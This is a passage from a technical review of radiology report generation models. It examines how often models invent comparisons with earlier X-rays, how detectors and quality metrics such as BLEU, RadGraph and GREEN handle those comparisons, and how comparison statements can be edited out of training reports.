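For *PadChest-GR* (2024), Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues split the reports of 4,555 studies from PadChest into single findings and used GPT-4 to classify any change over time that the radiologist had described. An earlier image was available for 31.7% of the studies. The reports described change for 11.4% of abnormal findings in studies with an earlier image, and for 7.4% in studies without one. Because studies without an earlier image were the majority, they accounted for slightly more than half of the descriptions of change (323 of 629).

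These percentages are much lower than those for MIMIC-CXR, but they are shares of individual findings rather than of reports. Coelho de Castro and colleagues also excluded any study with the label "unchanged", because they could not annotate it reliably, so the sample lacks many of the reports that depend most on comparison.

Figures from *MAIRA-2* allow a rough estimate of how often MIMIC-CXR reports without a usable earlier study still contain a comparison. If 92% of findings sections contain a comparison when an earlier study is available, as in the test set, and 64% of samples have such a study, as in the training set, those samples would account for 59 percentage points of the 75% background rate. The other 16 points would have to come from the remaining 36% of samples, so almost half of those would contain a comparison. The estimate mixes figures from two different sets of patients,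 so it shows only that such comparisons are probably common.

Even a longitudinal model can learn to invent comparisons from training reports that refer to missing images. Training only on each patient's first examination in the collection would not solve this, because many of those reports would also contain comparisons.

Some reports compare the current image with several earlier ones, so linking only one earlier study can also leave out images that the report refers to. Zhou and colleagues show one such report from MIMIC-CXR.

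The comparison section is a better guide to what the radiologist had seen. According to *MAIRA-2*, MIMIC-CXR reports rarely refer to earlier studies when this section says that no comparison was available. But developers have to read the section, not just check that it exists. *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024) found a comparison section in 97% of the emergency department examinations it studied, but that figure would include sections that read "None".

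### Differences between sections and patients

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, note that some radiologists put comparisons in the findings, some in the impression and some in both. A count that covers only findings sections, such as the one in *MAIRA-2*, therefore misses reports whose only comparison is in the impression. This variation also makes models harder to compare, since some write only the findings and others write both sections.

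Indirect evidence suggests that radiologists write more comparisons in impressions than in findings sections. In the experiment by Kang, Lee and colleagues described in the previous section, the model trained without clinical context wrote comparisons nearly twice as often in impressions as in findings sections. It may have learned this difference from the radiologists' reports, but confirming this would require counting the comparisons in those reports.

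None of the counts above separates inpatients from outpatients. Inpatients' reports probably contain more comparisons, because inpatients tend to have more X-rays. This explanation fits the data from PadChest-GR, where 34.4% of abnormal studies had an earlier image, compared with 26.2% of normal ones. These figures are all for chest X-rays, and the rates for CT and MRI reports could be quite different.

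### Why these counts do not predict a model's output

A model trained on reports of which 75% contain comparisons will not necessarily write comparisons in 75% of its own. As the effusion example showed, greedy decoding can turn a moderate probability into a comparison for every patient or for none. Banerjee and colleagues found that the radiologists' test reports referred to earlier examinations more often than their trained model's reports did.

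An overall rate also doesn't show how comparisons are distributed across images. Suppose half of all training reports contain one. If nearly all of these describe patients with tubes or pacemakers, a model can recognise the devices and will write comparisons mainly for those patients. If the comparisons are spread evenly, the model can't use the image to predict which reports contain them. Two collections with the same keyword count could therefore produce models that behave very differently.

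Of the 629 descriptions of change in PadChest-GR, 61% were "stable", 17% "improving", 11% "worsening", 9% "new" and 1% "resolved". A model that always wrote "stable" would therefore match most of these descriptions without seeing any earlier image.

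## How often single-image models invent comparisons

Two studies of single-image models trained on MIMIC-CXR found comparison statements in 43.0% and 51.6% of the generated reports. Other published figures range from below 1% to above 90%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

### The published counts

The 43.0% figure comes from *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) and is for a version of its report generator, RadTex, trained on unedited reports. RadTex was built mainly to train an image encoder to recognise disease, but it can also write findings and impressions from an image alone.

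Banerjee and colleagues obtained the 51.6% from their Llama 2-based model before they trained it to avoid comparisons. The findings and impressions it wrote for the test examinations averaged 1.34 comparison lines per report, against 3.4 in the radiologists' reports. The model also received the indication and the comparison section where available, so it often had a hint that an earlier examination existed. RadTex had no such hint, which may explain part of the difference.

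The comparisons also cluster within reports. If the model had distributed 1.34 comparisons per report at random, about 74% of reports would contain at least one. Only 51.6% did, and those averaged 2.6 each. This clustering would be expected if one invented comparison leads to others, although reports on patients with tubes and pacemakers probably also tend to contain several comparisons.

Newer studies tested other models. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched 3,858 findings sections written by an older generator, PromptMRG, for each of the 18 keywords that Ramesh and colleagues had identified, and reported the results in *RA-RRG*. *LLM-RG4* tested PromptMRG with a classifier instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three measures to assess impressions written by the medical model BiomedGPT in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically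 Decoupled Latent Steering*. All the figures in this table are for MIMIC-CXR test images.

| Model | Section | What the detector measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadTex | Findings and impression | Reports that match a text pattern | 43.0% |
| Llama 2 model | Findings and impression | Reports with any of 43 word fragments | 51.6% |
| PromptMRG | Findings | Reports with the word "unchanged" | 24.4% |
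| PromptMRG | Findings | Reports with any of four kinds of unsupported content | 89.6% |
| BiomedGPT | Impression | Share of the text inside cue phrases | 0.8% |
| BiomedGPT | Impression | Average probability from a classifier | 0.24 |
| BiomedGPT | Impression | Sentences with a cue phrase, per report | 0.22 |

PromptMRG looks either much better or much worse than RadTex, depending on which row is compared. The true share of reports with comparisons lies between 24.4% and 89.6%. The lower figure leaves out reports that use other keywords, such as "previous" (22.7%), without "unchanged". The higher figure also counts reports that mention earlier procedures, views the model did not receive or conversations with doctors.

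The classifier that produced the 89.6% figure also gave rates for six earlier models, ranging from 54.9% for CheXagent to 91.7% for R2GenGPT. It flagged 88.5% of the findings sections written by radiologists. Some models therefore produced unsupported content about as often as it appeared in the reports they had learned from.

Park and colleagues also tested a system that, like CXR-RePaiR, retrieves whole sentences from old reports to match a new image. The word "unchanged" appeared in 73.5% of its reports, about twice in each.

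### How the detectors work

A made-up report reads, "There is a left lower lobe opacity. The right effusion is no longer visible. Heart size is stable. No pneumothorax." It contains two comparisons. "Stable" is one, and "no longer visible" is the other because it implies that the effusion was visible before. Four keyword methods each produce a different result for this report.

| Method | What it matches | Result |
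|---|---|---|
| Pattern for "prior" and "compar" | Nothing | No comparison |
| 18 keywords | "stable" | One keyword |
| 43 fragments | "lower", "stable" | Two lines |
| Share of text in cue phrases | "stable" | 1 word in 20, or 5% |

Quigley and colleagues used a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text, to remove training sentences that contained "prior" or "compar" (which also matches "compared" and "comparison"). They used the same program to check the generated reports. The paper includes a report by the final version of RadTex, trained after this filtering, that still describes the outline of the central chest as "stable in appearance". The pattern misses such wording, so the 43.0% is probably too low.

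Banerjee and colleagues count the sentences that contain any of their 43 word fragments, ignoring capitalization. In the made-up report, their program wrongly flags the sentence about the opacity because it contains "lower", and it misses the sentence about the effusion that has disappeared. Its total of two is correct, but only one of the two sentences it flags is a comparison.

Park and colleagues counted one type of false alarm produced by the 18 keywords. In reports by their own system, 278 of the 869 uses of "increased" were in the phrase "increased interstitial marking", which describes fine lines visible on a single image.

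Li and colleagues measure the share of a report's text that belongs to cue phrases, such as "unchanged" or "compared with". They divide the number of tokens in these phrases by the length of the report, so a long report scores lower than a short one with the same comparisons.

The published scores also appear to contain errors. One BiomedGPT report of about 30 words contains the cues "stable", "unchanged" and "progression", so its score should be about 10%, but the paper gives 0.00. The model's average score is 0.8% on MIMIC-CXR and 15.8% on Stanford's CheXpert Plus, although it has slightly more flagged sentences per report on MIMIC-CXR. The 0.8% is therefore not reliable evidence that BiomedGPT rarely invents comparisons.

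**Classifier probabilities.** Li and colleagues also used FilBERT, a classifier developed by Ramesh and colleagues that estimates the probability that a text refers to an earlier examination. An average of 0.24 could come from probabilities near 1 for about a quarter of the reports and near 0 for the rest, or from probabilities of about 0.24 for all of them, so it does not mean that 24% of reports contain a comparison. Li and colleagues also list FilBERT values of 2.00 and 3.00 for individual reports, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

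*LLM-RG4* used the language model Llama 3 to answer yes-or-no questions about the content of reports. The researchers then trained a smaller classifier, DiscBERT, on its answers for 45,000 reports. DiscBERT checks 200 reports in about a second, while Llama 3 takes two minutes. Models like these can in principle recognise "no longer visible" as a comparison because they don't depend on a fixed list of words.

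### How accurate the detectors are

Banerjee and colleagues checked their 43 fragments on 165 reports, which five versions of their model generated for the same 33 examinations. A radiologist or a radiology trainee counted the lines in each report that referred to an earlier examination. The program found the same number in 135 reports, too many in 22 and too few in eight.

The program counted an average of 0.76 lines per report and the readers counted 0.63, but the difference between these averages understates the program's errors because overcounts and undercounts cancel out. The mean absolute difference was 0.23 lines per report. Together with the averages, this implies that the program counted a total of about 30 lines too many in some reports and about eight too few in others.

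Agreement on 82% of reports is also only about 10 percentage points better than a program that always answered zero would have achieved. Three of the five versions had been trained to avoid comparisons, and the readers found none in about 119 of the 165 reports (72%).

If the program overcounts by the same proportion across the whole test set, the unmodified model's true figure is about 1.1 lines per report, not 1.34. The readers found comparisons in 33% of that model's 33 reports. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, but the readers' result suggests that 51.6% is somewhat too high.

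In the second check, for *LLM-RG4*, doctors labelled whether 200 reports contained comparisons. Radiologists had written all 200, so the check did not involve generated text. A keyword list from earlier work found 99.3% of the reports with comparisons, and 90.5% of the reports it flagged contained one. DiscBERT scored 97.4% on both measures.

These percentages imply that about 47 of the 200 reports had no comparison. The keyword list wrongly flagged about 16 of them, and DiscBERT about four. False alarms on a third of such reports have little effect on the count when most reports contain comparisons, but they would greatly inflate it for a model that rarely writes comparisons.

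### General-purpose models

The models in the first table learned from radiology reports. General-purpose chatbots can also describe an X-ray, but it is less clear how often they invent comparisons. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) showed 856 X-rays one at a time to six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Depending on the model, 61.9% to 82.3% of the answers contained an error.

Those figures do not measure invented comparisons, which are not among the study's eight types of error. The main detector checks whether the findings in an answer match the patient's labels, so "the effusion has increased" counts as correct if the patient has an effusion. A second check, which used a language model as judge, could have classed the sentence as an invented detail, but that category also includes other inventions.

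LLaVA-Med is a medical chatbot that learned mainly from figures and captions in research papers rather than from hospital reports. Li and colleagues found almost no cue phrases in its impressions, and its average FilBERT probability was 0.05, compared with 0.24 for BiomedGPT. This is some indirect evidence that models pick up comparisons from radiologists' reports. A commercial chatbot may behave differently, since its training data could include such reports.

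### Whether a true comparison counts as invented

All these detectors read only the generated text, so they cannot tell whether a comparison is true. Researchers disagree about whether that matters. In the earlier effusion example, a model with greedy decoding writes "unchanged" for every patient. Its score depends on the definition:

| A comparison is a hallucination if | Share of reports |
|---|---|
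| The model's input does not support it | 100% |
| It is false | 58% |
| There was no earlier examination | 30% |
| It names a finding that the patient does not have | 0% |

Park and colleagues use the first definition, as do Kang and colleagues. *CCD* (2025) applies the same standard to text in the prompt, calling a mention of earlier X-rays "counterfactual" when the model has only one frontal view, even though the patient may well have had those X-rays.

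Other papers define hallucination in one way and count it in another. Quigley and colleagues describe hallucinations in general as plausible but incorrect. That definition would exclude a comparison that happened to be correct, but their program counts every match. Li and colleagues write of references to examinations "that do not exist", but most of the comparisons they counted were probably for patients who had an earlier X-ray, because most MIMIC-CXR test samples have an earlier study, as the figures from *MAIRA-2* showed.

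Wang and Li define hallucinations as factually incorrect findings. Their main detector would give the 0% in the last row, because every patient in the example has an effusion.

The first definition is the most practical for a single-image model, because researchers can apply it without knowing the patient's history. It also counts a comparison that is right by luck as a fault. But it does not measure how often a comparison would mislead a doctor. A model that writes "unchanged" mostly about stable patients can score the same as one that often reports false improvements. Telling these two models apart requires the earlier images or reports.

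Even the first definition leaves borderline cases. If the comparison section in the prompt lists an earlier X-ray, the model has reason to write that one exists, but not that an effusion has improved since then. Li and colleagues also count "chronic" and "long-standing" as cue phrases, although a healed rib fracture can look old on a single image.

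## How common quality scores treat an invented comparison

Most quality scores compare a generated report with the reference report that a radiologist wrote about the same examination. In MIMIC-CXR, most reference reports contain comparison statements. An invented comparison that happens to match the reference can therefore score as high as a genuine one, and a report that avoids comparisons can score lower for omitting them. The size of the effect varies between scores.

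### Word overlap

N-gram metrics count the words and word sequences that the generated text shares with the reference. BLEU-1, the simplest form of BLEU, is the share of generated words that also occur in the reference. If the generated text is shorter than the reference, BLEU-1 multiplies this share by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the generated text. Unigram F1 balances precision (the share of generated words that match) against recall (the share of reference words that the model produced).

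The next table shows both scores for the made-up effusion case from the theory section, with the same proportion of each kind of report. Suppose the model can write either "small left effusion" or "small left effusion unchanged", and the references use the same wording.

| Reference | Share | BLEU-1, plain | BLEU-1, "unchanged" | F1, plain | F1, "unchanged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small left effusion | 0.30 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.857 |
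| … unchanged | 0.42 | 0.717 | 1 | 0.857 | 1 |
| … increased or decreased | 0.28 | 0.717 | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

All three words of the plain text match a four-word reference, but the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU-1 score to exp(1 − 4/3) = 0.717. The plain text averages 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.717 = 0.80, while the text with "unchanged" averages 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.75 = 0.855. Even when the effusion has grown, the text with the false "unchanged" scores higher than the plain text, at 0.75 compared with 0.717.

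Against a four-word reference, the plain text has a unigram precision of 1 and a recall of 3/4, so its F1 is 2 × 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.857. Its average F1 is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.857 = 0.90. With "unchanged", the average is 0.30 × 0.857 + 0.42 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.75 = 0.89, so the plain text scores slightly higher. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, gives the same results here if it weights precision and recall equally.

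The outcome also depends on how common "unchanged" is in the references. If 30% of references remain plain, adding the word raises the average BLEU-1 score once more than 21% of references contain it, and the average unigram F1 score once more than 47% do. If the prompt shows that an earlier X-ray exists, the share containing "unchanged" rises to 60%. Text with the word then averages 0.90 on both metrics, while the plain text averages 0.72 on BLEU-1 and 0.86 on unigram F1.

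A real report has many more words, which may make it long enough to avoid the brevity penalty. An extra "unchanged" then raises BLEU-1 only if it matches more often than the report's other words do. That match rate can be low. *STRIVE* (Maeng, Kang and Suk, 2026) lists BLEU-1 scores between 0.31 and 0.41 for eight single-image models on a longitudinal version of MIMIC-CXR. If no brevity penalty lowered those scores, a word with a 42% chance of matching would match more often than the average word in any of those models' reports. BLEU-1 also ignores what a word refers to, so "unchanged" after "effusion" can match a reference in which only the heart is unchanged.

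### Lists of findings

Clinical-label metrics avoid the problem of wording by reducing each report to a fixed list of labels. CheXbert F1 measures agreement on the presence or absence of 14 categories (*RadEval*, 2025), which are 12 disease findings, support devices and "no finding".

The list has no label for change. "Small left effusion" produces the label "pleural effusion: present", and adding "unchanged", "increased" or "decreased" does not alter it. In the effusion case, every generated sentence therefore gets full marks against every reference. A model could report every worsening as an improvement and keep its score, as long as the finding remained present. Only a change that makes a finding appear or disappear, such as "the effusion has resolved", affects the labels.

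Most invented comparisons neither raise nor lower the CheXbert F1 score. A stable score after comparisons are removed shows that the model still names the same findings, but not whether its reports contained comparisons in the first place.

### Clinical entities and relations

RadGraph F1 covers more of the text. It uses the annotation scheme from *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), in which radiologists label words as Anatomy or Observation and mark the relations between them. The paper gives "increased" as an example of an Observation. A word that modifies an observation is also labeled an Observation, and a "modify" relation links the two. A word describing change can therefore count toward the score twice, once as an entity and once through its relation.

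The original form of RadGraph F1 averages the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations. Suppose that the program marks all the words in the effusion case as entities and links the others to "effusion". Against a reference with a comparison, the plain text has three of the four entities and two of the three relations, so it scores (0.857 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.83. A text with the wrong change word scores (0.75 + 0.667) / 2 = 0.71. On average, the plain text scores 0.88 and the text with "unchanged" scores 0.87. If an earlier X-ray is known to exist, the text with "unchanged" scores 0.88 and the plain text 0.83.

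Matching also depends on the exact word, so "stable" gets no credit where the radiologist wrote "unchanged". Yet a report can miss the change entirely and lose few points. In an example from *Libra* (2024), the reference describes a pleural effusion that has worsened since the prior scan. A candidate report that correctly describes the worsening gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.86, and one that only notes the effusion "again" gets 0.80. The gap is wider in ROUGE-L, where they score 0.47 and 0.22.

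Change words also make up a small part of a report. *RadGraph2* (Khanna, Dejl and colleagues, 2023) added eight types of change to the annotation scheme, including the appearance, worsening, improvement and resolution of a condition and the removal of a device. In its 575 training reports, these types account for 1,316 of 16,913 entities, or 8%. Of these, 62% record no change, close to the 61% in PadChest-GR.

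### Scores that count errors

Other scores estimate how many mistakes a radiologist would find. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to compare a generated report with its reference and count six types of error:

- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that is not in the reference
- the omission of a comparison that describes a change from a prior study

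The types come from ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 pairs of reports. The fifth type counts a comparison as an error only if it is missing from the reference report, so a model that guesses "unchanged" is not penalised if the radiologist also wrote "unchanged". The sixth type penalises a single-image model for leaving out a comparison that it could not have known.

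The GREEN score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and clinically significant errors. A report that correctly names the effusion but omits a significant comparison scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. In the effusion case, if every missing or false comparison counts as one significant error, the plain text averages 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65 and "unchanged" averages 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71.

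These figures depend on how the judge interprets the sixth type of error. Strictly, "unchanged" does not describe a change, and if omitting it did not count as an error, the plain text would average 0.86. But a sample summary in the GREEN paper lists failing to mention "the absence of disease progression" as a typical omission, so the judge does sometimes penalise a report for not mentioning stability. The same summary illustrates the fifth type with a discussion between doctors, which is invented but is not a comparison, so a count of type-five errors can include more than invented comparisons.

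The judge must also decide whether an error is significant, because insignificant errors do not affect the score. *FineRadScore* (2024) uses the same six error types to correct reports line by line. It instructs its judge to treat a nonexistent comparison with otherwise correct content as an error that would not change the patient's management. Its example is a consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) described as stable when there is nothing to compare it with. A GREEN judge that followed this rule would not lower the score for such inventions.

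On the 200 ReXVal pairs, the GREEN model matched the radiologists' count of significant errors 65% of the time for the fifth type and 68% for the sixth. It did much worse on false findings (34%) and missed findings (38%). However, rare errors are easier to count correctly because the count is usually zero.

RadCliQ is designed to predict radiologists' error counts. Ostmeier and colleagues describe it as a combination of word overlap, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph overlap. It has no separate measure of comparisons, so an invented comparison can affect the score only through these components, and the word overlap and RadGraph results above largely apply to RadCliQ too.

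Newer error counts keep the same basic design. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reprints the GREEN prompt with its six error types. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses 12 categories, including "Comparison/Progression", and asks the judge to specify the kind of error. Both prompts give the judge the two reports but no information about what the generator had seen, so the judge cannot distinguish a guess from an observation.

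### A test with original and edited references

Banerjee and colleagues tested how the references affect scores by comparing the same generated reports with 1,383 original references and with edited references from which GPT-4 had removed many of the comparisons. They trained three versions of their model to prefer reports without comparisons, giving full, half or no weight to lines unrelated to comparisons. These versions averaged between 0.28 and 0.42 comparison lines per report, compared with 1.34 for the unmodified model.

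| Model | RadGraph F1, original | RadGraph F1, edited | RadCliQ, original | RadCliQ, edited | BLEU-1, original | BLEU-1, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.2005 | 0.1924 | 1.391 | 1.378 | 0.239 | 0.253 |
| Full weight | 0.1937 | 0.1932 | 1.335 | 1.285 | 0.203 | 0.239 |
| Half weight | 0.1746 | 0.1755 | 1.419 | 1.362 | 0.187 | 0.221 |
| No weight | 0.1968 | 0.1952 | 1.360 | 1.316 | 0.200 | 0.232 |

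On the original references, the unmodified model has a higher RadGraph F1 than all three alternatives, but only its lead over the half-weight version is significant. On the edited references, the full-weight and no-weight versions score slightly higher than the unmodified model, but none of the three alternatives differs significantly from it. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence on its own.

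On RadCliQ, where lower is better, none of the three versions differs significantly from the unmodified model when the original references are used. With the edited references, all three score better than the unmodified model, but only the full-weight version does so significantly. On BLEU-1, the unmodified model scores higher than all three versions with both sets of references. Its lead over each version is significant with the original references, but with the edited ones only its lead over the half-weight version is significant.

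Comparing each model with itself is more informative, because its reports are the same in both columns. Editing the references lowered the unmodified model's RadGraph F1 by 0.008 and changed the other models' scores by less than 0.002. BLEU-1 rose by 0.014 for the unmodified model and by 0.032 to 0.036 for the others. RadCliQ improved by 0.013 for the unmodified model and by 0.044 to 0.056 for the others. All three metrics moved in favour of the models with fewer comparisons, as expected from the arithmetic. Banerjee and colleagues did not test these shifts for significance. The shifts probably understate the effect, because the edited references still contained 1,717 of the original 4,749 comparison lines, according to a keyword count.

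Another result shows that these scores are a poor measure of invented comparisons. A fifth model, which had further ordinary training on edited reports, scored best on all three metrics with both sets of references, but it also had the highest share of reports with comparisons, at 56%. Its gains elsewhere in the report far outweighed any loss from invented comparisons.

### Scores as training rewards

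Developers increasingly use these scores to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several reports on an image, a program scores them, and training makes the best-scoring ones more probable. In the effusion case, next-token training leaves the plain sentence with its 30% share, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whichever text has the highest average score.

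With BLEU-1 as the reward, that text is "small left effusion unchanged" for every patient. With unigram F1 or RadGraph F1, it is the "unchanged" sentence when the prompt shows that an earlier X-ray exists, and the plain sentence otherwise. None of these three rewards would favour "increased". A CheXbert reward gives all four sentences the same score, so it does not discourage invented comparisons. Limits on how much training can change the model would weaken these effects.

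Even training meant to reduce hallucinations can fail to penalize invented comparisons. *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) uses two rewards. One is an F1 score for 14 findings, which ignores most comparisons. For the other, GPT-3.5 compares sentences from the generated and reference reports, so an invented comparison that happens to agree with the radiologist's could still earn credit.

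*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* combines CheXbert rewards with the average of three RadGraph scores. The strictest requires each entity to have the right relation to the right target. Under this score, an "unchanged" attached to the wrong finding would not receive full credit, but a lucky guess about the right finding still could.

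Published experiments confirm that the choice of reward can distort reports. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards based on RadCliQ, BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning) and GLEU (a variant of BLEU) improved all seven quality scores, while a RadGraph F1 reward improved only the RadGraph F1 score and led to very short reports. *REVA-PO* (2026) found that strings of medical keywords can score higher on RadGraph F1 than a readable report, and that a BLEU-4 reward gave better results on the other metrics.

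None of the seven scores in the first experiment measures how often a model invents comparisons. Very short reports would probably contain fewer, and a reward for word overlap could well produce more, but testing this would require counting comparisons before and after training.

### Scores built for change

Several groups have developed scores for the comparisons themselves. The earliest of those discussed here is the temporal entity matching score in *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing*. A program extracts words from a list of terms for progression, which an expert radiologist reviewed. If Gᵢ is the set of such words in generated report i and Rᵢ the set in its reference, then

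precision = Σᵢ |Gᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / Σᵢ |Gᵢ|

recall = Σᵢ |Gᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

The score is the F1 of the two. *Libra* uses a similar score, Temporal Entity F1, which gives 1.0 to the candidate that reports the worsening effusion and 0 to the one that notes it "again". *RadEval* recommends it as particularly useful for detecting temporal hallucinations.

For a single-image model, the effect is close to the opposite. In 100 patients from the effusion case, the references contain 70 change words. A model that always writes "unchanged" produces 100 change words, of which 42 match, giving a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.60 and a score of 0.49. A model that samples comparisons as often as radiologists write them scores 0.31. A model that never invents a comparison matches none of the 70 words and scores 0. The score does fall when a comparison disagrees with the reference, but a model still scores higher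 by guessing than by making no comparison.

The formula also doesn't account for which finding each word describes. A report that describes a larger effusion and an unchanged opacity gets a perfect score when the reference describes an unchanged effusion and a larger opacity, because both contain the same two change words.

Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, point out that word matching penalises harmless differences in wording, such as "enlarged" for "increased in size", and misses changes in the position of tubes. They instead use a language model to find the comparison sentences, identify the finding in each and label it improved, unchanged or worsened. On 500 hand-annotated reports, the model reached an F1 of 94.0% for finding the sentences, compared with 82.7% for an existing method.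 For the direction of change, it reached 83.8%, compared with 78.5%, and it scored lower on worsened findings than on unchanged ones.

Even with better labels, a model can still match many references by guessing. If most labels in the references are "no change", a model that always writes "unchanged" will agree with most of them. Wang and colleagues also caution that radiologists may leave out stable or minor abnormalities, so a reference may lack a comparison even when there was something to compare.

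*TIM* (2026) derives change from the CheXbert labels of two successive reports. Adding its components for modelling change raised the F1 for stable, improving and worsening findings from 0.78 to 0.84. With this method, a model can get credit for describing both examinations correctly without writing any comparisons. But if an effusion grows from small to large, its label is "present" both times, so the method would class it as stable.

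Maeng and colleagues trained part of their system with a reward based on six labels: new, increased, stable, decreased, resolved and none. The reward averages three F1 scores: one for mentioning any change status, one for its general direction and one for the exact label. They wanted a reversed direction to lower the reward more than a missed change would. But when the correct label for a single finding is "increased", the published formula gives 1/3 to both "stable" and "decreased", because each gets credit only for mentioning a status.

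Guessing is also rewarded here. Among effusion patients with an earlier X-ray, always answering "stable" gets an average reward of (1 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.73. The system receives earlier examinations, so it could do better by comparing them, but a high reward alone would not prove that it had. The paper also introduces Longitudinal Change Concordance, which measures agreement with the reference on changes in each disease but also doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

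### Telling a seen change from a guess

Every comparison from a single-image model is a guess, so counting the comparisons is more informative than any measure of their agreement with the reference. If a longitudinal model makes a correct comparison, it could come from the images, the wording of the earlier report or the most common answer. Separating these requires changing the scoring or the model's inputs.

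In *BrainDiff*, Patel and Liu (2026) did both for a system that compares brain MRI scans. They sorted the changes described in reports into four classes and used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class. In their data 46% of cases are stable, but a model that always answers "stable" scores only 25% because it is right about only one of the four classes. BrainDiff scored 41.7%. The program that reads the labels from reports recovered only 81.1% of them from the reference reports, so even a perfect model could not have scored 100%.

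Another test gave the model a different patient's scans and measured how far its RadGraph score fell. The full score was 0.384. Scoring one patient's reference report against another's gave 0.247, or 64% of that total. The earlier report added a further 26%, and the correct scans added the remaining 10%. Most of a respectable score therefore did not depend on the patient's scans. The 10% does not measure comparison alone, because swapping the scans also removes information about the patient's current condition.

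In a second test, aimed more closely at comparison, Patel and Liu showed the model the two examinations in reverse order and left the earlier report unchanged. Reversing the order should often turn a reported improvement into a worsening if the model compares the scans, but not if it copies the earlier report. The reported direction of change flipped in 22.5% of cases for a basic version of the model and in 27.3% for a version trained to rely more on the images. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the test did not establish that the training had helped.

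## Removing comparisons from the training reports

One remedy for invented comparisons is to remove comparison statements from the training reports. Researchers have tried deleting words, sentences and entire reports, and have used language models to rewrite the text. Editing leaves some comparisons in place and also deletes some descriptions of the current image.

### Four sentences to edit

How well an edit works depends on what a sentence records about the current image.

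| Radiologist's sentence | Edit from the text alone |
|---|---|
| "No significant interval change" | Delete it |
| "Resolved opacities in the left mid lung" | "No opacities in the left mid lung" |
| "Heart size is stable" | No correct version |
| "Compared to the prior radiograph, there is increase in airspace opacity" | "There is increase in airspace opacity" |

The remark about interval change contains nothing about the current image, so an editor can cut it without loss.

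The mention of resolved opacities has to be rewritten to say that there are none. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to turn resolved conditions into absent ones. A program that can only delete words cannot do this, because deleting "resolved" would imply that the opacities were still there.

"Heart size is stable" doesn't contain enough information to be rewritten correctly without the comparison, because the heart could be normal or enlarged. Ramesh and colleagues suggested "heart size is abnormal" as a replacement in their test reports, but nobody could choose that wording from the sentence alone. They also print a report in which the outlines of the heart and nearby structures "are unchanged". The person who edited it by hand deleted the sentence, while both of their editing programs left a fragment with no verb. The patient's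 previous report might state the size of the heart, but none of the editing methods described here uses that report.

Deleting the opening phrase of the last sentence still leaves a comparison in the word "increase". This is easy to miss because "increased" can also mean whiter than normal. A full edit would say only that there is an opacity, but the report would still include the diagnosis of pneumonia, which may have depended on the increase. Nguyen and colleagues print a similar case as an example of successful cleaning. Their edit removes the reference to an earlier study but keeps "slightly improved lung volumes".

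### FilBERT and GILBERT

Ramesh and colleagues chose 103 reports to cover all 18 of their comparison keywords and edited them by hand. They trained two editing programs on about 80% of these reports and tested them on the rest, about 21 reports. Both programs start from BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical abstracts and papers.

FilBERT is a filter that flags sentences that seem to refer to an earlier examination. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, then rewrites the flagged sentences, using a prompt that includes 29 example sentences. Rewriting every sentence in MIMIC-CXR would have cost an estimated $92,000, and the filter reduced this to $16,560. Li and colleagues later reused FilBERT to score generated reports.

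In the test, FilBERT classified 90.7% of sentences correctly, wrongly flagged 5.55% and missed 3.70%. These percentages fit three false alarms and two misses among just 54 sentences. False alarms do less damage than misses, because GPT-3 should leave a sentence without a comparison unchanged, whereas a missed comparison stays in the training data.

GILBERT labels each token KEEP or REMOVE. In "hilar prominence suggestive of pulmonary hypertension, unchanged", it should keep the first six words and remove "unchanged". GILBERT is cheaper to run than GPT-3. Because it never adds a word, it cannot invent a finding, but it also cannot repair a sentence.

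Ramesh and colleagues scored each program by comparing the tokens it deleted with the hand-edited versions. FilBERT with GPT-3 had an F1 of 0.56, and GILBERT had 0.84. GPT-3 did worse when it received two or more sentences at once (0.45 to 0.47), and its smaller versions scored 0.23 to 0.37.

The difference between 0.56 and 0.84 probably exaggerates GILBERT's advantage over GPT-3. For example, one report begins "Again seen are heterogeneous opacities". The hand edit and GILBERT both removed only "again", which leaves "Seen are heterogeneous opacities". GPT-3 also removed "seen are", which is better English, but the two extra deletions count as errors.

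GILBERT sometimes deletes too much. In another report, the radiologist wrote that an abnormality might be due to changes after radiotherapy, but that a recurrence of cancer could not be excluded. GILBERT deleted the harmless explanation, possibly because it contained the word "changes", and left "however, of malignancy cannot be excluded".

### What remained in the edited collection

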